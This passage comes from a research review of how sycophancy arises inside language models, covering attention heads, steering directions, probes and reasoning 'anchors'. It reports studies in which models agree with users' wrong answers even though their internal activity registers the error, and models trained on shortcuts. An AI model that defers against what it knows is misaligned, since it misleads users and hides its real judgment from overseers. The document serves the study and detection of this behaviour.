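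Seven of the ten strongest early heads were also among the top ten in the version of Llama without chat training, but their average effect there was less than half as large. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found, that much sycophancy is in place before preference training. However, the prompts for this comparison stated the wrong answer as a fact, without mentioning a user. The heads may respond to any suggested answer, so finding them does not show whether the model defers to the user or treats the suggestion as evidence.

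Noël's *Belief Without Justification* instead traces sycophancy in ten of eleven open models to a single weight matrix outside the attention heads. The two results need not conflict, because a change at any point between the user's opinion and the model's answer can alter the answer.

### Agreeing with a true claim and with a false one

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared replies that agree with a user who is right with replies that agree with a user who is wrong. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only items the model reliably answered correctly. The right answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best answer, and the model had to give it in at least 40 of 50 samples.

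Subtracting the average activity for all other replies from the average for one kind of agreement gives a direction in the space of possible activity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such directions align, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true and false claims had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The model's activity therefore distinguished the two kinds of agreement even when the visible behaviour, repeating the user's answer, was the same.

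This does not require a separate mechanism for sycophancy. Suppose the activity has one component of length a for agreement and another of length t, at right angles to it, for the truth of the claim. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for agreeing with true claims is the sum of the two components and the direction for agreeing with false claims is their difference. Their similarity is then

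(a² − t²) ÷ (a² + t²).

This value is close to 1 in early layers if the model has not yet computed whether the claim is true, and close to 0 once both components are equally strong. We would expect the measured pattern from any model that represents agreement and truth separately.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also added each direction to the model's activations to see whether it changed only the intended behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for false agreement raised that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest side effect averaged 1.0 point. But they had selected items the model knew, so its agreement with true claims was already at its maximum and could not rise. On TruthfulQA, where they did not select items this way, subtracting the direction lowered false agreement from 49.8% to 45.3% and agreement with true claims from 6.2% to 6.0%. The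 intervention was still selective, but it removed less than a tenth of the false agreement.

### A signal that the user is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models detect the user's error with the same attention heads they use to judge isolated statements. In twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed between users with right and wrong opinions, then ranked them again by how much it changed between true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two lists shared 57 of 72 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. When Pandey told seven of the models to lie, 25% to 74% of the top heads matched those for sycophancy.

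Training could change the behaviour without removing this signal. When Meta updated Llama from version 3.1 to 3.3, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the lists still shared 51 of 72 heads. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B to correct users who were wrong and agree with those who were right, which reduced its sycophancy from 28% to 2%. A probe trained to recognise wrong users still distinguished true from false statements almost as well as before (AUROC 0.836, down from 0.844). Matton and colleagues likewise found that models trained on a shortcut retained some ability to grade solutions.

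This evidence does not fully support the title's claim. Chen and colleagues point out that comparing right with wrong opinions probably identifies heads that respond to truth rather than to the opinion. In Gemma-2-2B, where sycophancy was 28%, the signal could also come mostly from cases where the model resisted the user.

Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with every wrong user. A probe trained on wrong users still transferred to false statements with an AUROC of 0.85, so the information was present. But Qwen3-8B also judged only 50% of isolated statements correctly, the same score as a model that called everything true. Its failure may come from a general tendency to approve, like that of the grader that accepts every sum.

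The sharing is weaker for opinions that have no right answer. Pandey found that many of the same heads were active when models agreed with such opinions, but the heads' output pointed in an almost unrelated direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* finds that models differ in how much factual and opinion sycophancy share representations. A probe that works for factual errors may therefore miss deference on other topics.

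### Where reasoning turns towards the user

The models in these studies mostly had to answer at once. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that reason before answering. Each science question came at the end of a conversation designed to create emotional pressure, and the user suggested a wrong answer. The models had answered the questions correctly in more than half of ten neutral trials.

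To measure each sentence's effect on the answer, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. He called the sentence a sycophantic anchor if accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower in the runs that started after it. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. In one example, the model favoured the right answer until it mentioned a tsunami that had destroyed the village of the user's grandmother, then switched to the user's suggestion.

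At least one anchor appeared in 87% of the sycophantic answers, while only 13% of the correct ones contained a sentence that raised accuracy by as much. The choice of questions partly explains this difference. A model that starts with a good chance of being right and ends up wrong must lose accuracy at some point, but a model that stays right needs no sudden rise. "Commitment" may also be too strong a word for what happens at an anchor. Duszenko counted 1,462 anchors in 101 sycophantic answers, or about 14 each, so accuracy must have recovered repeatedly between these 50-point drops.

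Probes at the end of the prompt identified upcoming anchors with 55% to 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. At the anchors themselves, accuracy was 73% to 78%. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning, although a weak probe does not rule out an earlier influence from the prompt.

It is also unclear how much information the internal activity adds beyond the written reasoning. With a lower threshold of 20 points, probes on the Llama model were 92% accurate, compared with 77% for a classifier that saw only the words. For Falcon-H1R-7B, the word classifier did better, at 76% compared with 67% for the probes.

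### From a mechanism to a contrast gap

Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here that an opinion in the prompt can make a model give wrong answers to questions it can otherwise answer. The question stays the same, so its difficulty cannot explain the change, and restoring a few attention heads brings back most of the right answers. Because this restoration leaves the opinion's text in the prompt, it also helps separate the effect of the opinion from incidental effects of extra text, which deleting the opinion cannot do.

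But their analysis covers only questions on which a wrong opinion changed the model's preference. For Llama, these were 32.8% of the questions it could demonstrably answer. A question counted if any one of three wrong opinions had this effect, so a single wrong opinion chosen at random would change the preference on fewer questions. A contrast gap also includes questions the model cannot answer and, in many designs, rewritten questions that are harder.

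Testers could estimate how much of a gap comes from the opinion by restoring the same heads on every item in both test sets. If those heads carry the whole effect, accuracy should then be the same whether the user is right or wrong, apart from differences in difficulty, and any other remaining gap would need another explanation.

The test would have to include users who are right. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of removing attention heads only when the user gave a wrong opinion or none, so a model that had stopped using suggestions altogether would look like a success. Training against sycophancy can also make a model ignore suggestions, even correct ones. A head may also have several functions, and removing it removes them all. *The Geometry of Yes* describes a similar problem, in which suppressing directions linked to positive emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

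The most detailed causal results come from models with at most 30 billion parameters, far smaller than current flagship systems. Researchers must also know the shortcut in advance, because the methods require pairs of prompts that differ only in that cue.
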